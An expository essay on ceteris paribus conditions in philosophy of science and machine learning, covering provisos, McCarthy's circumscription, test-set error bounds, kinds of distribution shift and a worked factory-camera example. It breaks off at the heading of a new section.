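# Ceteris paribus conditions in machine learning: why the list of assumptions stays incomplete, and how practitioners work without it

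## What a ceteris paribus condition is, and what a learned model assumes

Ceteris paribus is a Latin phrase that means "other things being equal". Scientists attach it to a generalisation that usually holds but can fail when an outside factor changes or interferes. A ceteris paribus condition is a condition, often unstated, that must hold for such a generalisation to stay reliable. This use of the phrase is oldest in economics. In 1662 William Petty, probably the first writer to use the phrase in an English publication, argued that if new mines doubled the silver a man could get for the same labour, corn would be as cheap at ten shillings a bushel as it had been at five, ceteris paribus (*Ceteris Paribus Laws*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011).

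Machine learning models also depend on ceteris paribus conditions. A model trained on ten thousand photographs to detect faulty parts relies on the lighting, the parts and the meaning of "faulty" staying the same. Its engineers do not list everything that must stay the same, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a complete list is possible or necessary.

### One economic law and two distinctions

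*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) begins with the law that when demand for a product rises while supply stays constant, the price rises. The law fails if large numbers of buyers behave irrationally, if sellers do not know that demand has risen, or if a natural disaster disrupts the market. An economist can write in an exception for each of these, but the list of events that might interfere seems endless. Adding "unless something interferes" covers them all, but the law may then mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

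*Ceteris paribus laws* (2002), by the philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz, distinguishes two kinds of ceteris paribus claim, comparative and exclusive. In a comparative claim, an increase in X leads to an increase in Y, provided that every other relevant factor that X does not influence stays the same. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, whether the road is wet or dry, so long as it is the same in both drives being compared. An exclusive claim requires disturbing factors to be absent, not just constant. Planets move in ellipses only if no force other than the sun's gravity pulls on them appreciably. A second strong pull spoils the ellipse even if it never varies. The price law is both comparative and exclusive, because supply must be equal in the two situations being compared and regulations that forbid price rises must be absent.

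The distinction matters because an experimenter can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the experimenter splits a sample at random, raises X in only one half, and compares Y. Apart from chance, random splitting spreads every other factor evenly over both halves, including factors nobody has thought of, though it doesn't remove them. The result strongly confirms the claim only for the population the sample came from. Raising X may also have an unnoticed side effect that changes Y, as when a new teaching method does better because its novelty motivated the teachers.

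Exclusive claims are either definite or indefinite. A definite claim lists the factors it excludes, so anyone can rewrite it as a strict law of the form "every A that also meets condition C is a B". In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) attribute this kind of "ceteris paribus" to laziness, since the speaker could give the exact condition but chooses not to. An indefinite claim excludes all disturbing factors, whatever they may be. The usual example is "Birds can fly", because even if we exclude penguins, broken wings and oil-soaked feathers, some other bird will still be unable to fly.

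### Training, testing and deployment

A learned model is a prediction rule that a training procedure fits to examples, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. In an invented example, a factory stamps small metal parts, coats them and sends them along a belt under a lamp and a camera. The model takes each picture as input and returns "sound" or "defective", and a jet of air blows the parts labelled defective off the belt.

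To build the model, engineers first collect pictures, and inspectors label each one. The engineers then split the labelled pictures at random into three sets, as the university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes. On the training set, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. On the validation set, the engineers compare several models trained in different ways and keep the best. They use the test set only at the end, to measure how often the chosen model errs. After deployment, the model sorts new parts that nobody has labelled.

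The test pictures have to be separate from the training pictures because a model can label every training picture correctly and still do poorly on new ones. For example, a rule that gives every picture the label of the most similar training picture makes no errors on the training set, since each picture there is most similar to itself. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. He adds that results fail to carry over from benchmarks to the real world for many reasons.

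One of those reasons is the random split. Like random assignment in an experiment, it makes the training and test pictures agree, apart from chance, in lamp, lens, coating and everything else, listed or not. Because the lamp was the same for both sets, the test cannot show what happens when the lamp changes. In some cases, Seldin recommends training on earlier examples and validating on later ones to estimate how much performance varies over time. Even then, the engineers learn only about changes that occurred while they were collecting data.

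### The test-set guarantee

For a fixed model, the test yields an exact mathematical guarantee. Score each test case 1 if the model errs and 0 if it is right. The average score over n test cases is the measured error. The true error is the probability that the model errs on a fresh case from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, puts a ceiling on the chance that the two differ by ε or more. The ceiling is 2e^(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small number δ, solve for ε, and the result is the bound that Seldin gives for a single prediction rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

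|true error − measured error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the camera's model is wrong on 2% of the test pictures, its true error lies between about 0.6% and 3.4%, and a range calculated this way will contain the true error for at least 95 test sets in 100. The margin would be 13.6 points with only 100 pictures and 0.14 points with a million. The formula has no term for the size of the model or the difficulty of the task, so it applies equally to a rule with one adjustable number and to one with billions.

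The bound does require that the model be fixed before anyone consults the test set. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the one-sided form, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), and warns that it gives no automatic guarantee when the same sample both fits and evaluates the model. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin is about 1.2 points. The paper also gives a bound that stays valid for any linear rule fitted to the same cases that test it, but for a rule with ten inputs that margin is about 28 points. Engineers who use one test set only to pick the best of 100 finished models need a smaller increase, from 1.2 points to about 1.9.

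Careful engineers can meet that requirement, but the same-distribution assumption is harder to meet because it depends on the factory as well as the engineers. Under this assumption, test and deployment cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training cases. (Here, a probability distribution specifies how often each combination of picture and right answer occurs.) Seldin states that the results are not valid without this assumption.

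The derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations. Suppose the 10,000 test pictures come from ten batches of parts, and the parts in each batch are so alike that the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The engineers then have ten independent observations instead of 10,000, and the margin is 43 points.

True error is defined as the error rate on cases from the source that supplied the test. The formula has no term for deployment, so it applies there only if the source stays the same. Suppose after a month one in ten parts arrives under conditions absent from the test pictures, while the other nine arrive as before. If the true error under the old conditions is 2%, the overall error can be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, depending on how the model handles the parts seen under new conditions. More test pictures taken under the old conditions would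 not narrow that range.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a real case. A startup wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to give blood as the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. Testing it on random samples from that collection would have given an excellent score with a narrow margin of error. The score would have been correct for a population of sick older men and healthy students, but no doctor would ever see that population.

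Deployment can also break the assumption by itself. Seldin gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network. Once operators use its predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions no longer hold. Deciding to deploy a model therefore requires a judgement that goes beyond its test score. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky describe two tiers of inference. The model generalises from training cases to new cases, and people infer that the deployment setting will resemble the test setting. The measured accuracy holds beyond the test set only if the human inference is right. They argue that statistical learning theory cannot justify this inference without circularity, because the theory already assumes it.

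### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training cases and the deployment cases. Dive into Deep Learning sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Below, x is the input, here a picture, and y is the right answer.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not. For example, suppose the factory starts making a larger size of the same part. The pictures look different, but a person would judge any given picture the same way as before.

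Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, P(y), while the distribution of pictures for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a worn tool upstream may produce more scratched parts, but the scratches look the same as before. This alone can change the error rate. If a model misses 20% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones, its overall error is about 1.4% when 2% of parts are defective and 2.9% when 10% are.

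Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and their correct labels. For example, if the customer decides that hairline scratches are no longer acceptable, some pictures that used to be labeled "sound" should now be labeled "defective". In the textbook's extreme case, all the labels flip while the inputs stay the same, so nobody could detect the shift from the inputs alone.

Each definition of shift that holds something fixed is a comparative ceteris paribus claim, and the methods for correcting that shift depend on the claim. Under covariate shift, engineers can retrain the model with each training picture weighted by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. This works only if P(y | x) has stayed fixed and every kind of picture that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in training. If the training set has no pictures of large parts, for example,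 there are none to weight more heavily. According to the textbook, learning a robust classifier is impossible if nothing is assumed about how the two distributions differ.

A physical event can also fit more than one category. Oil on the lens changes the pictures, which looks like covariate shift. If the streaks resemble scratches, the oil also changes the relation between picture and answer, because a picture that used to indicate a defective part now often shows a sound part seen through a dirty lens.

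### A dozen conditions for the factory camera

An engineer listing what has to stay the same for the camera might begin with the lamp. Each entry in the table below brings the next to mind.

| Condition | How it might fail | What that brings to mind |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is as bright as it was for the training pictures | The bulb ages | Other sources of light |
| No new light reaches the part | Someone leaves the loading door open on a sunny morning | What the light passes through before it reaches the sensor |
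| The lens is as clean as before | Oil mist settles on it | The person who wipes it |
| The camera keeps its height and angle | The cleaner knocks the bracket | Movement of the part under the camera |
| The belt runs at its usual speed | A supervisor speeds it up for a rush order and the pictures blur | Spacing on a faster belt |
| Parts arrive singly and the same way up | The feeder lets two overlap | The surface that faces the camera |
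| The supplier's coating reflects light as before | The supplier changes to a glossier one | Anything else on the surface |
| Parts arrive without residue | The washing crew buys a detergent that leaves a film | Other changes upstream |
| The machines cause the same kinds of defect | A new cutting tool leaves burrs where the old one left scratches | Who decides whether a burr counts |
| The inspectors who labelled the pictures used one standard | The night shift passed scratches that the day shift rejected | The standard itself |
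| The customer's tolerance stays the same | The customer begins to reject hairline scratches | Changes that leave the parts untouched |
| The software delivers pictures in the same form | An update sharpens every picture | Automatic brightness correction, and so the lamp again |

Some of these failures are sudden and others are gradual; Dive into Deep Learning mentions traffic cameras, whose lenses degrade with wear. Conditions can also fail in combination. A slightly dim lamp and a slightly glossy coating may each be harmless alone but hide a scratch together. An engineer who has tested twelve conditions separately still has 66 pairs left to test.

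Almost every condition on the list requires something to be the same as it was when the engineers took the training pictures. If the lens was dirty then, a clean lens is no better for the model than an equally dirty one. Even stray light is harmless if the same amount was present in training. The pictures record the state of the factory that month, but they don't show which features of it mattered. The model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not tied to it elsewhere. The list then includes a condition that no inspector would think relevant to defects.

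### Three meanings of "cannot be enumerated"

A reader of the table who concludes that the conditions cannot be enumerated may mean that the list is endless, so that however many factors the engineer excludes, another remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this claim about birds that can fly, and Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, reports that some writers think it plausible that an exact specification of such a regularity would have to be infinitely long. Stray light on the belt also seems to have endless possible sources, such as the loading door, a welder's flash, a torch or a reflective jacket.

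Another objection is that the list cannot be expressed in the available vocabulary. A metal bar's length grows in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on the end, or a rigid casing holds the bar in, and so on. Earman and colleagues reply that this list is indefinite only in a language that avoids the terms of physics. A physicist can complete it by saying that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary. For the camera, one sentence of optics can similarly replace the conditions on the lamp, the door and the lens: "The light that reaches the sensor from a sound part matches the light in the training pictures, within a stated tolerance." That sentence does not cover the inspectors' standard or the customer's tolerance, which are not facts about light. Donald Davidson thought that, as a rule, generalisations outside physics become precise only with the help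 of another science's vocabulary.

The third possibility is ignorance. The list might be finite, even short, with every entry a plain sentence, but nobody knows the entries beforehand. "The washing crew must not change the detergent" is easy to write down once a change of detergent has ruined a week's sorting. Earman and colleagues distinguish this case from an endless list because further research might reveal the missing conditions, and the scientist lacks knowledge of the world rather than a philosophical analysis.

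An endless list can be easy to express, since "no light source other than the lamp" excludes infinitely many sources in seven words, while a list with a single entry can be unknown. Better vocabulary can sometimes also exclude a change that no one foresaw. The optical sentence rules out the film that the detergent leaves, because the film changes the light that comes from a sound part. It does not rule out the new cutting tool, because sound parts look just as they did before and the burrs are a defect that no training picture contains.

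## The view that the list can never be completed

### The rowboat and circumscription

Around 1960 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. He soon ran into the fact that nobody can list all the preconditions of an ordinary action, which he called the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. A programmer can add further conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and any reader can still think of another.

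In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals* of the same paper, McCarthy makes the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Suppose someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge or rule one out. If you exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. If you tell him the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, then that a sea monster might swallow it. He makes no logical mistake. You could add that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considers this cheating. People solve the puzzle without being told this, and McCarthy wanted a program that could do so too.

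His remedy was circumscription, a rule for drawing conclusions that a program's facts don't prove. The program assumes that a thing has a certain property only if the facts imply that it does. The programmer writes the general rule without listing its exceptions, for example "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it". If the facts don't imply an obstacle, the program concludes that there isn't one.

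Formally, let A(P) be a sentence that states the program's facts about a property P. The circumscription of P in A is the schema

[ A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) ] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

Φ stands for any property that the program's language can express. If the facts would remain true with Φ in place of P, and everything with Φ also has P, the schema lets the program conclude that everything with P has Φ. In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and Φ is the property of being A, B or C. The facts remain true if we replace "is a block" with Φ, and everything with Φ is a block. The program may therefore conclude that A, B and C are the only blocks.

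Preconditions work the same way. Suppose a program is planning to move block A onto block C, and its facts include three things that could prevent the move: A or C is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or A is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" yields the conjecture that nothing else can prevent the move. If A and C are both blocks with nothing on top, and A is light enough, the program concludes that the move will work. It can also get some of these premises by circumscription. If the only stated fact about position is that A is on B, it conjectures that nothing is on A or C.

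Circumscription allows a new fact to remove an old conclusion, which ordinary logic does not. A program that has concluded that A, B and C are the only blocks must withdraw that conclusion when it learns that D is also a block. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) introduced a later version, and most of its applications minimise abnormality. The program assumes that each thing is normal in every respect unless its facts imply otherwise.

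Circumscription lets the programmer avoid writing an endless list of conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the boat leaks. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention ensures this in a puzzle, but in a real river crossing, he says, the conclusion is a hypothesis to check. The program also needs separate, subject-specific guidance about which conjectures to make and when to withdraw them. The choice of terms also matters because a program that describes blocks by which one is on which can reach different conclusions from one that uses heights and positions.

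Minimising exceptions doesn't always single out the sensible answer, either. Suppose a door is closed and someone performs the action of opening it at time 2. The sensible conclusion is that the door stayed closed until then, which involves one change. But a history in which the door opened by itself at time 1 also involves only one change, because opening an open door changes nothing. The original method allows both histories, although logicians have since devised versions that rule out the second.

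The rowboat example is evidence that the list is endless, at least in practice. McCarthy refers to an "impractical and implausible number" of qualifications, not an infinite number, and his evidence is that people can always think of another. The example doesn't show that the list is impossible to express, because "unless something prevents it" covers every entry. McCarthy admits that, taken literally, such a sentence means only that a tool can be used unless it can't, but he values it as a prompt to plan on using the tool.

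The factory engineers make the same kind of conjecture when they deploy the camera. They have checked their dozen conditions and know of nothing that would stop the model from working, but they would have concluded the same the day before the washing crew changed the detergent.

### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher Hempel (1988) argues in *Provisoes* that a mature scientific theory does no better than a rough common-sense rule like the one about the rowboat. He asks whether a theory can lead by logic alone from one observation to another, using the elementary theory of magnetism as his example. Scientists understood words such as "metal bar" and "iron filings" before they had the theory, which adds words such as "magnet" and "north pole".

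The prediction has three steps. Iron filings cling to a metal bar, so the bar is a magnet. If a magnet is broken in two, each piece is a magnet, and the poles of the pieces attract or repel each other. So if the two pieces hang close together at the same height on long thin threads, they will turn until they form a straight line.

None of the three steps is a strict deduction. The filings might be sticking to a lead bar coated with glue, or a magnet under the table might be holding them in place. If the bar breaks at a high temperature, the pieces may lose their magnetism. Even if both pieces are magnets, a strong outside field could turn them parallel to each other, or a draught could spoil the alignment. The theory of magnetism allows all these possibilities. To derive the straight line, the physicist has to add that the pieces turn only under the magnetic forces they exert on each other.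 Hempel calls this kind of assumption a proviso. It is essential to the prediction, but scientists usually leave it unstated.

Newton's theory also needs provisos, as the example of elliptical orbits showed. Physicists can use his laws to calculate what a given total force will do to a planet, but not to establish that gravity is the only force present. A proviso is therefore a claim about one application of a theory, and the physicist has to make it again for each case.

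Hempel argues that the words scientists had before the theory generally can't express the proviso, because the physicist needs the theory's own terms to exclude other magnetic fields. He says the wording may "perhaps" also require terms from outside the theory, and his examples suggest why, since the laws of attraction and repulsion don't mention draughts or heat. He compares a theory to a calculating instrument that turns some observations into others. Such an instrument would need a manual saying when to use it, and nobody could write that manual in the language of the instrument's inputs.

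A learned model is an extreme case of such an instrument. The factory's model takes brightness values as input, and the assumption that the customer's tolerance is unchanged can't be expressed as a condition on those values, though the engineers can state it in English. Hempel's argument shows that a list can be inexpressible in a particular vocabulary, but not that every vocabulary will fail. For the heated bar, Earman and colleagues use richer terms, covering the exceptions with a sentence about external stresses.

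The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had suggested treating such escape clauses as probabilities. Under the theory, filings would then cling to a magnet only with some probability p, and occasional interference would no longer contradict it. Hempel replies that the theory of magnetism contains no such number. How often draughts and stray fields interfere is far outside its scope. Someone could measure the frequency in one laboratory, but the result would hold only while that laboratory's draughts stayed much the same. The error rate from a test set likewise holds only while the conditions that produced the test data stay much the same.

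Provisos also make it harder to learn from a failed prediction. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine had already argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with many background assumptions, so a failed prediction refutes the set without showing which member is false. Hempel goes further and says that even a comprehensive set of theoretical principles entails no prediction, because the deduction still depends on a proviso. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, points out that this stronger claim depends on Hempel's refusal to accept "there are no disturbing factors" as a premise. If he accepted it, a finite set of premises would be enough to entail a prediction.

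### "Or something like that"

That observation is also a general reply to the claim that the list is endless, because one finite clause, "in the absence of disturbing factors", can cover it. The clause also covers exceptions to exceptions. For example, hammering on the end of the heated bar makes the prediction fail, but soft hammering on a nearly frictionless surface only makes the bar slide, so the prediction still holds. The objection to the clause, which Lange finds behind Hempel's discussion, is the same as for the price law: the law is false without the clause and appears to be empty with it.

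Lange argues that the ceteris paribus clause has content because physicists share an understanding of what counts as a disturbing factor. They agree well enough to judge whether one is present without first measuring how far the bar expanded. He adds that every rule depends on some shared understanding. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he notes that one can always find a second reading of a rule that agrees with the first on all past cases but differs on new ones. Adding another rule about how to read the original rule wouldn't help, because it too could be read in more than one way. If a complete statement of a law must be intelligible to someone with no background understanding, then no law has ever been completely stated.

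Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, discusses chemistry's law of definite proportions, under which a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because it is a continuous network of aluminium and oxygen atoms in which chromium atoms replace some of the aluminium at random. The amount of chromium per unit of oxygen can differ fivefold between samples. Polyoxyethylene is also an exception, because its molecules are long chains with special groups at the ends, and the proportions vary with the length of the chains. A chemist might therefore write that the law holds "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that".

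This sounds vague, but the obvious improvement, "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", leaves out DNA, which also lacks definite proportions. DNA is not a network solid, because it comes in separate molecules, and strictly speaking it isn't a polymer, because its repeated units are of two kinds and follow no fixed order. Yet it resembles ruby in that similar units replace one another at random, and polyoxyethylene in that its molecules can be any length. To cover the same cases as the original, the improved clause has to read "a network solid or a polymer or something like that".

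A chemist could add DNA to the clause by name. Lange doesn't claim to have proved that a fully explicit clause with the same coverage is impossible, but he argues that the terms in such a clause would get their meaning in the same way as the vague ones. For example, to know what a network solid is, a chemist has to know in what ways a solid must be like ruby. When a new case raises doubts about "identical" or "small", chemists explain those words further, and Lange expects them to keep doing so case by case, without reaching a final version.

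Earman and Roberts worry that such a clause makes honest testing impossible, since scientists could quietly change what counts as interference whenever the data went against them. Lange answers that explicit wording doesn't prevent this. Chemists who had written "network solid or polymer" could still rescue the law by declaring that DNA had been a polymer all along. Others can stop them by giving reasons against it, and the same kind of reason is available when the clause is vague. Lange also describes a man who says he can run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus. His listeners can accept a muddy track or an injured leg as an excuse for failing, but if he fails on a dry track in good health and blames the fact that it was the third Sunday in March, he no longer means anything by the clause.

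The clause also depends on what people want the law for. When scientists discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant, they didn't know that the size of the molecules, their attraction to one another and the shape of the container cause small deviations. According to Lange, they needed to know only about influences common enough and large enough to matter for their purposes, so an unknown cause of negligible error doesn't belong on the list.

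Lange concludes that ceteris paribus clauses are nothing to worry about, but his examples do support one form of the claim that the list is inexpressible. Better terms may extend what a list covers, but however the list is worded, the reader at some point has to recognize that a new case is relevantly like the old ones.

His reassurance only partly applies to learned models. Chemists can judge whether DNA is like ruby because they know why the law fails for ruby. Inspectors in the factory can likewise agree that a picture taken in fog differs from the training pictures in a way that matters. But the model may rely on a shortcut, such as a faint reflection that happened to accompany scratched parts. A change in that reflection would then disturb the model, and the inspectors would have no reason, from their shared understanding, to see it as a disturbance.

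### Small worlds and green cheese

One alternative to listing the exceptions is to estimate how likely they are. McCarthy considered this for the missing bridge, but objected that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they haven't yet set up the possibilities to which they would assign probabilities. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of statistical theory, used the term "small world" for a simplified set of possibilities that an analyst treats as complete. David Chapman quotes him in *The probability of green cheese*, a chapter of Chapman's online book at Meaningness, as saying that choosing a small world may be a matter of judgement, for which it is "impossible to enunciate complete and sharply defined general principles".

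Chapman returns to the rowboat example and tries to assign a probability to each possible outcome. The probabilities must add up to 1. He guesses 0.01 for a missing oar, about the same for a hole in the boat and 0.001 for a broken arm, and then asks about electric eels, an Ebola epidemic and an invasion from space. He calls these "unenumerable unknowns", because there are always more things that might happen. He says that an analyst who keeps adding them will eventually exceed a total of 1, but that stopping early will underestimate the chance of failure.

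Infinitely many small probabilities don't always add up to more than 1, as Chapman concedes in a footnote. If the first mishap has probability 0.01 and each later one is half as likely as the one before, the total is 0.02. Chapman answers that such numbers would be artificial and that nobody could justify them. That is a reasonable reply, since nothing about rivers suggests that the seventh mishap on a list should be half as likely as the sixth. But then the problem is that nobody knows how likely the unlisted mishaps are, and the length of the list no longer matters.

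The usual solution is to add a catch-all outcome, "something else happens", and give it whatever probability seems right. This keeps the list short and makes it complete by definition. But to get the probability right, the analyst would need to know how often everything left out occurs, including things nobody has thought of. Chapman therefore describes the catch-all as a probabilistic model of the entire rest of the universe. He adds that a supernova could stop the crossing when its first gamma rays arrived. The catch-all's probability is also hard to update after an observation, because the analyst has to say how likely that observation would be if "something else" were true, and no definite prediction follows from "something else".

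Chapman allows that someone who rows regularly may have good enough estimates. A long record of crossings includes many kinds of mishaps, whether or not anyone listed them in advance. The record stays informative as long as the river and the boat remain roughly the same.

His main example is a thought experiment about a telescope. An astronomer gets an email from a colleague abroad who has seen a strange explosion in a lunar crater a few dozen metres across. She points the telescope at the crater. A spectrometer measures the brightness of the light at each wavelength, and software compares the result with a large database of known materials and reports green cheese, with probability 0.9837.

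She doesn't believe it, and she is right not to, though nothing is wrong with the data or the algorithm. The number depends on the assumption that nothing unusual lies in the path of the light. The telescope was cleaned that day, and a crumb from the cleaner's sandwich may have fallen on a lens. A metal box is supposed to keep such things out, which is a form of shielding, but someone may have left its shutter open. But it would be odd for a crumb to fall on the same day as the email. She remembers that it is April Fools' Day, so perhaps her colleagues have altered the software. Then she recalls a radio interview in which a spokesperson for the Chinese space agency promised Western scientists a "special surprise", so someone may really have scattered cheese over the crater.

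Some invented numbers show how much the probability can change while the spectrum stays the same. Suppose that, before the reading, she gives cheese in the crater one chance in a billion and cheese on the lens one in a million, and that either would produce this reading. After the reading, the probability of cheese in the crater is about 0.001. If she then thinks of the prank and gives it one chance in ten thousand, that probability falls to about 0.00001. If the interview leads her to give cheese in the crater one chance in ten thousand as well, it rises to almost one half. A catch-all hypothesis with one chance in a million would have been far too small to cover the prank, and she could not have known this before thinking of the prank.

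Chapman says he has no idea whether real spectrometry software works this way, so the example isn't evidence of how often instruments give misleading results. It does show that a probability calculated inside a small world depends on that world being adequate, and the calculation doesn't test whether it is.

Critics reply that statisticians can model every kind of uncertainty that Chapman names in his writings on probability. Weather forecasters deal with chaos, and there are standard methods for missing data and for quantities that change over time. Measurement error is one of the oldest subjects in statistics, which grew partly out of astronomers' efforts to combine imperfect observations. Because a model may itself be wrong, statisticians check models against data and average over several of them. In another chapter, Chapman accepts that probabilistic methods are indispensable in many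 technical fields, but he objects that they handle only known unknowns and don't address unknown unknowns or the question of what is relevant.

The critics are right about every source of error that somebody has identified, because the software can include a known problem, such as a dirty lens, among its hypotheses. The remaining disagreement is about model error, which also divides statisticians. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that checking a model is separate from updating probabilities within it, because the truth may not be among the candidates. Others reply that the analyst should then add candidates, perhaps including models that grow as the data require. This is often good advice, but the larger set is still limited, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. Chapman's argument therefore supports the claim that some conditions are unknown beforehand, but it doesn't show that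 they are infinite in number or impossible to put into words.

### What error bars leave out

The same issue arises when scientists report how accurate their predictions are. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) starts from the traditional distinction between statistical and systematic errors. Statistical errors come from sources with a known probability distribution. Systematic errors come from all other sources, such as a distorted measuring device, an unbalanced selection of data or an inaccurate model. Random noise also counts as systematic if nobody knows its distribution. Standard methods can estimate statistical errors, but scientists have to add assumptions to estimate systematic ones. Scorzato asks which assumptions are acceptable for assessing the assumptions of the model.

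The camera's margin of 1.4 percentage points covers only statistical error. The wider range of 1.8% to 11.8% depended on the added assumption that one part in ten would arrive under new conditions. If the real share were three in ten, that range would also be wrong, and the test pictures could not reveal the error.

Scorzato rejects two ways of avoiding the question. One is to rely on data without any assumptions. However much data there is, infinitely many models fit it, and for any given prediction, infinitely many of those models make it. This is also true of deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most recent AI. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network can approximate practically any function. An engineer could therefore add any desired prediction to the data as another example, and some setting of such a network would fit all the examples. Two networks could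 give the same answers on every training and test picture and still give different answers for the first part with a film of detergent on it. The choice between them depends on the network's design and details of the training procedure, as well as on the data.

The other way is to accept only assumptions that have passed tests. Scorzato objects that scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries, in every circumstance they could think of, before they found that the laws do not always hold. No test can establish in advance all the contexts in which an assumption will fail. This argument rests on our ignorance of the conditions, and it applies to physics as much as to machine learning. It doesn't justify distrusting every assumption equally, because Newton's laws remained extremely accurate over the range in which people had tested them. Knowing that range is valuable even if it doesn't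 show what happens outside it.

A model's reported confidence can rise on unfamiliar inputs, when it should fall. Scorzato cites research showing that the most common measure of a network's confidence tends to become more overconfident as inputs move further from the training distribution. Researchers have also made images that people can't tell apart from correctly classified ones, and networks have misclassified them with a reported confidence above 99%.

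Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, generalizes these observations, arguing that every prediction rests on a finite choice of variables, data and types of model, which he calls the frame. He writes that whatever lies outside the frame doesn't widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". The article synthesizes existing literature and reports no new experiments. Fauriat discloses that a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, generated its prose. He says that he chose the direction of the argument, revised the text over many rounds and stands by the result, and he acknowledges the irony of using such a tool to warn against automated reasoning.

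The thesis has a simple form in probability theory. An analyst who wants the probability of an outcome Y averages over the circumstances X that might affect it:

Pr(Y) = Σ Pr(Y | X = x) · Pr(X = x).

The sum runs over the values of the variables that the analyst included in X. If X describes the lamp and the lens, the formula accounts for uncertainty about both, and great uncertainty about the lamp can produce a wide range for Y. But a condition that stayed constant while the engineers collected their data, and that nobody included in X, adds no term to the sum. Fauriat illustrates this with a turkey that is fed every morning. The turkey is most confident of being fed again on the morning before the holiday, and its record of past feedings contains no sign that they will stop.

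His historical examples vary in strength. He says that financial risk models before 2008 did not produce the scenario of mortgages failing together in many different places, so they gave no wide range for it. This fits the thesis well. He also cites the space shuttle Challenger, where the analysis did not include "with sufficient salience" how the rubber seals behaved at temperatures outside the calibrated range. That wording suggests that the analysts gave a known condition too little weight, which is a different failure from not thinking of it.

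The thesis is also too strong. A factor can be absent from the model's variables and still affect the error bars if it varied while the engineers were testing. If the factory's lamp flickered during the test month, the flicker caused some of the errors they counted, even if no one noticed it. The test misses factors that stayed constant during it and changed later, or that later began to vary in a new way.

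Fauriat goes through the standard tools for measuring uncertainty and finds the same limit in each. A sensitivity analysis varies only the quantities already in the model. Averaging over several models covers only the models in the collection. Conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction so that the ranges contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, but it guarantees this only if the new cases are sufficiently like those used to set the ranges. Engineers' safety margins have a similar limit. If a designer makes a beam 1.5 times as strong as the expected load requires, this protects against a heavier load, but not necessarily against a kind of failure the designer never listed. Errors can also go unnoticed when specialists chain their models together, because each specialist treats the previous model's output as fact and drops its uncertainty.

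Fauriat argues that a second procedure for checking whether the frame is adequate would have the same problem, because it would also work from a finite list of things to check. He supports this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. He expects machine learning practitioners to object that the problem belongs to the era of handwritten rules, but he thinks the frame has moved into the training data, the design of the network and the measure of success that training optimises, and that larger models still learn within it.

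The regress shows only that no procedure can certify a list of conditions as complete, which is less than Fauriat's language sometimes implies. A list might still be complete even if no one can prove it, and a second check can find conditions that the first one missed. Fauriat accepts that some frames are demonstrably better than others for some problems. He says people can discover a missing condition by running into it as they explore or by hearing about it from someone with a different point of view.

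## The view that the conditions can be stated in full

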